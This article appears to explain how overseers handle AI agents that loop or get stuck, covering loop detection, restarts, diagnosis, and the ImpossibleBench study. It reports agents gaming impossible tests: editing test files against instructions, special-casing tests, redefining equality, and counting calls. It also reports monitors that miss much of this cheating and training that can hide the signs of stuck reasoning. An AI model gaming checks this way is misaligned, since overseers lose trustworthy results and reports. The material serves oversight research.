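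The researchers call the result an infinite agentic loop, a fault in the code that lets an agent keep making model or tool calls with no guarantee that it will stop. The calls don't have to be identical, so the problem is broader than an agent repeating one action.

One of their examples comes from an open-source project called Bisheng, which lets a model search the web:

1. The program sends the conversation so far to the model.
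2. If the model asks for a web search, the program adds the request and a reply to the conversation.
3. The program sends the longer conversation back to the model, and repeats this until the model stops asking for tools.

The code contains a break command, but it only ends the handling of one batch of tool requests. If the model keeps generating search requests, nothing in this part of the program stops it.

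The cost also rises faster than the number of calls, because the model reads the whole conversation each time. Suppose the first call reads 1,000 tokens and every later call reads 1,000 more than the last. Ten calls then read 55,000 tokens in total, while 100 calls read about five million, roughly 92 times as many.

Hou and colleagues built a program, IAL-Scan, that looks for this fault without running the agent. It translates code from eight frameworks into a common form and reconstructs the paths by which one step can trigger another. It then checks whether a limit covers every path that can keep making expensive calls or adding to the conversation. It flagged 74 possible faults among 6,549 code repositories, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects.

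That is fewer than 1% of the repositories, but IAL-Scan may have missed others. Such a fault can also be serious, because an outsider could exploit it with a request or document that keeps the agent running at its owner's expense.

A scan of the code can find a missing limit before anyone runs the agent, but it can't show whether a particular run is making progress. An agent with a reasonable limit of 500 steps can still waste 490 of them. Hou and colleagues leave out failures that are not visible in the code.

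### What a false stop costs

Repetition is easy to detect, so an overseer might be tempted to end every run that contains a loop. Chen and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show what this would have cost on 300 tasks:

| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a loop | 49 | 54 |
| Other runs | 23 | 174 |

Ending the looping runs would have caught 49 of the 72 failures. But it would also have lost the 52% of looping runs that succeeded, lowering the overall success rate from 76% to 58%.

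An overseer can use a sign like this to decide which runs deserve a closer look. Whether the look is worthwhile depends on what it costs and what is at stake. Suppose 100 runs contain a loop and 52 of them would succeed. A person can check each run for $2, and correctly judges 90% of the runs that would succeed and 90% of those that would fail. These are the net returns from this point on, for two kinds of task:

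| Response | Finishing costs $1, success is worth $10 | Finishing costs $20, success is worth $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue every run | $420 | −$440 |
| Stop every run | $0 | $0 |
| Check every run and continue the promising ones | $216 | $172 |

For the cheap task, the best response is to ignore the loop, because the rest of the run costs so little that even an accurate check costs more than it saves. For the expensive task, a check is worth its cost, because continuing every run loses money and stopping every run gains nothing. Checks are most useful when continuing and stopping are both plausible and a mistake would be expensive.

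In the example, a failed run costs only money. If a run could damage a database, the overseer should pause it during the check.

### Hints and fresh starts

An overseer can also try to get a stuck agent moving again, most easily with an automatic hint. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that uses an open-source model to run a series of programs for analysing DNA data. The model often repeated a tool call because it failed to recognise that it had finished a step. When the software detected this, it prompted the model to write a summary. It did so 14 times across six sessions, and the repetition stopped after 12 of these hints. In the other two cases, the agent continued until it reached the cap on calls.

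In this system, a repeated call was often a sign that the work was done, so treating it as failure would have been a mistake. The hint was also safe to try, because the cap still limited the damage if the hint didn't work.

Hints don't always change what a model does. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small language models that repeated a call they had just seen fail. Adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls lowered the rate of exact repeats by 17 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a 44-point drop to a 12-point rise, so the instruction may have helped a lot or made things worse.

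Preventing the model from writing the same call again had a clearer effect, reducing the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure from 31% to 8%. The models wrote different calls rather than reformatting the blocked ones. But when Chen and colleagues blocked repeated calls, Qwen3-8B solved no more tasks than before.

The study also tried deleting the failed step from the agent's log, a small version of a fresh start. This worked badly because the model then saw exactly the text that had led to the mistake, so it tended to make the same call again. *Feedback That Backfires* concludes that the text the model sees after a failure should differ from what it saw before, but by something other than the failed call.

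An overseer could follow this advice by restarting the accounting agent with a note that the record has no valid value, leaving out the failed corrections. The coding experiment on restarts fits the same pattern, since restarts that could reuse the earlier edits helped and plain restarts barely did. A plain restart can still work if the model makes some of its choices at random.

### Asking for a diagnosis

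A more demanding response is to make the agent explain what went wrong. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reflect on its mistakes whenever it seemed stuck, but this didn't help. The model solved 24.3% of tasks with reflection and 25.1% without it.

*Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* (Kadu and Krishnan) reports much better results on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent makes small corrections to its approach every three steps. After five low progress scores in a row, a slower process looks for the cause of the failure and must produce a way to reproduce it, an explanation, and a verified fix.

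With this method, a Qwen3 model of the same size solved 75.4% of the tasks, up from 35.1%, and GPT-5 solved 88.1%, up from 46.3%. But on the Qwen model, searching through several possible courses of action with the same amount of computation came within 2.7 percentage points of this method's result. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on this particular way of detecting and diagnosing failure, and extra computation may explain much of it.

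The rule of five low scores could easily misfire. Suppose a productive agent gets a low score on half of its steps, at random. The chance of at least five low scores in a row during 30 steps is 37%. If the overseer responds with a diagnosis, the false alarm uses a little computation and the agent carries on. If the overseer ended the run instead, the same rule would end more than a third of the good runs of that length.

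An overseer can ask for the same things without special software. The accounting agent might have answered that the formatting tool fails on every record with a missing value. Someone could test this in a minute, then repair the record or tell the agent to skip it. An answer such as "I am close to a solution" is much less useful, because nobody can check it and agents' forecasts of their own success are often poor.

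Asking what the agent has ruled out is useful for the same reason. An overseer can check the answer against the log to see whether the agent tested those possibilities and then stopped returning to them. The answer also helps if the overseer decides to restart the agent or hand the task to a person.

When an agent is revising a document, the overseer can compare successive drafts. If they no longer differ in meaning, more revisions are unlikely to help, and stopping saves money. However, the agent may be stuck on a bad version. Having another model judge the quality of every draft could reveal this, but the judging may cost more than the revisions it prevents.

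### Tests that no correct program can pass

A stuck agent can waste money or, worse, find a way to satisfy the measure of success without doing the task. Coding agents, for example, usually have to pass tests, which are short programs that check whether the code gives the right results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat when no correct program can pass.

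They took competition problems and real software issues from two standard benchmarks, and had a language model change the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. They changed a single expected result in one version and added a test that contradicted an existing one in another. For the software issues, they discarded any altered tests that the original correct solution still passed.

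The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions rather than the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Any agent that passed must therefore have cheated.

On the software issues, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the competition problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. Agents used four main methods:

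- editing the tests, although the instructions forbade it
- recognising the particular test and returning whatever it expected
- redefining what "equal" means, so that every comparison came out true
- counting how often the test called a function, so as to give different answers to the same question

More capable models generally cheated more often, although the newer Claude models in the study cheated less than an older one. All of these models are more than a year old, so current models may cheat at very different rates.

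When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average pass rate on the unaltered software issues rose from 80% to 83%, but their average cheating rate on the contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. If 100 tasks in 1,000 had contradictory tests, these averages would imply 27 more passes on the sound tasks and five more cases of cheating. If half of the tasks had contradictory tests, they would imply 15 more passes and 25 more cases of cheating. The longer an agent has been stuck on a task, the more likely the task is to be impossible, so the risk of letting it continue grows.

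Zhong and colleagues also let agents that found an error in the task submit a message asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Legitimate performance fell only slightly. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate, so an overseer can't assume that every model will use it.

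Clear instructions reduced cheating too, but much more on some tasks than on others. On competition problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions. When it was told to stop if it found a flawed test and not to tailor its code to the tests, the rate fell to 1%. On the software issues, stricter instructions lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

Cheating can look like a breakthrough to an overseer, because in both cases the number of passing tests may stay the same for a long time and then jump. After such a jump, the overseer should check what the agent changed before accepting the result.

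Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero but made the agents worse at legitimate tasks, because they could no longer learn from failed tests. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on legitimate tasks and stopped the most direct kind of cheating, though they could still write code that recognised each test.

### Rewarding the appearance of progress

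Training an agent on the same signs of progress may improve its work, but it can also make the signs less informative. If a developer rewards a coding agent for every file it opens for the first time, the agent may learn to open files it doesn't need, and an overseer who counts new files will see what looks like steady exploration.

Besides their main method, DeLoop, Chen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for every repeated call that returned the same result. The share of its runs that contained a loop fell from 57.3% to 15.0%, but the share of tasks it solved barely changed, from 25.1% to 24.7%. An overseer who looked only at loops would have thought the agent had improved a lot.

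The researchers also gave this version the test in which a model takes over just before a repeat, at 250 such points:

| Next action | Untrained | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the call | 15.6% | 5.6% |
| Takes the action that later broke the loop | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| Ends the run with an answer | 3.6% | 26.0% |
| Takes some other action | 45.2% | 32.0% |
| Writes something the software can't interpret | 14.8% | 17.6% |

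The model became no more likely to choose the action that had broken the loop in the original run. The largest change was that it ended the run far more often, which also avoids the penalty. The reward didn't distinguish between finding a better step and stopping, and nothing here suggests that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

Training on repetition can have effects beyond this one. With DeLoop, the share of remaining repeated calls that returned something new rose from 29.9% to 69.8%. The model got better at repeating a call only when the result might change.

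A developer can protect against misleading signs by keeping at least one measure out of training. If an agent is trained to avoid repeats, the overseer could judge it by hidden tests or by how well a second agent performs using its notes. Such a measure can still become less useful if developers repeatedly choose the version of the agent that scores best on it, because that selects for the score even without training on it.

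### Reading what the agent writes

If the counts are unreliable, an overseer can read the agent's reasoning and log. This often helps, for example when a note shows that a false belief is keeping the agent in one place. But a written explanation can be wrong even when it is plausible, and it may leave out the reason for an action.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether language models could detect the cheating in their experiment, where every cheating agent had passed a test that no correct program can pass. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the competition problems, but only 42% to 65% on the software issues, which are more realistic and involve many files.

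An overseer can avoid some of this uncertainty by checking actions directly. Comparing the test files before and after a run reveals every edit to them, whatever the agent wrote about it. On the contradictory software tests, such edits made up more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models, so this comparison would have caught most of it. GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods, so it would have missed much more of their cheating.

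Developers also need to be careful about training on the agent's reasoning. If an agent lost reward whenever it wrote that it was stuck, it could avoid the penalty by getting unstuck or, usually more easily, by no longer mentioning it. The overseer would then read more confident reasoning from an agent that was flailing as much as before. Rewarding results and leaving the reasoning out of the reward avoids directly creating this incentive, though it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete or accurate.

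### Many attempts and a reliable checker

So far, the overseer has been judging one run at a time. The decision changes when many agents can attempt the same problem and a program can reliably check whether a solution is correct. A failed attempt then uses only its share of the computing budget, and nobody has to predict which attempt will succeed.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution, and 5,000 have a chance of over 99%. An overseer can therefore stop individual attempts early. The planner's best restart rule, for example, ended more than 99% of its attempts without a solution.

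All this depends on the checker. In 1,000 attempts, we would expect one correct solution and 999 wrong ones. Even a small chance of accepting a wrong solution matters a great deal:

| Chance that the checker accepts a wrong solution | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1% | 10 | 9% |

A program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof can come close to the first row, if someone has stated the theorem correctly. Software tests usually fall short of it, because a program can pass them and still be wrong. If agents can also edit the tests or write code to fit them, a larger team will find more ways to cheat as well as more solutions, so a checker that works well for one agent may be too weak for a thousand.

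The attempts also have to differ. If every agent starts with the same text and makes the same early mistake, the team may produce 1,000 versions of one failure. An overseer can count the distinct approaches the team has tried, though deciding which approaches are distinct is as hard here as it was for novelty search. Agents can save work by sharing useful results, but a false conclusion can mislead the whole team if it is shared.

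Large teams of agents are suitable only when a failed attempt does no harm. Agents can try thousands of proofs or programs on isolated computers, but a thousand accounting agents with write access to the same live database would have made the problem much worse.

Even when attempts take little effort and the checker is perfect, someone has to decide when the whole team should stop. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agents can't solve a problem, and otherwise each attempt has a 1% chance of solving it. After 100 independent failures, the chance that they can solve it falls from 50% to 27%. After 500, it is 0.7%. Although a single failure is weak evidence, hundreds of them are strong evidence that the team needs a different approach.
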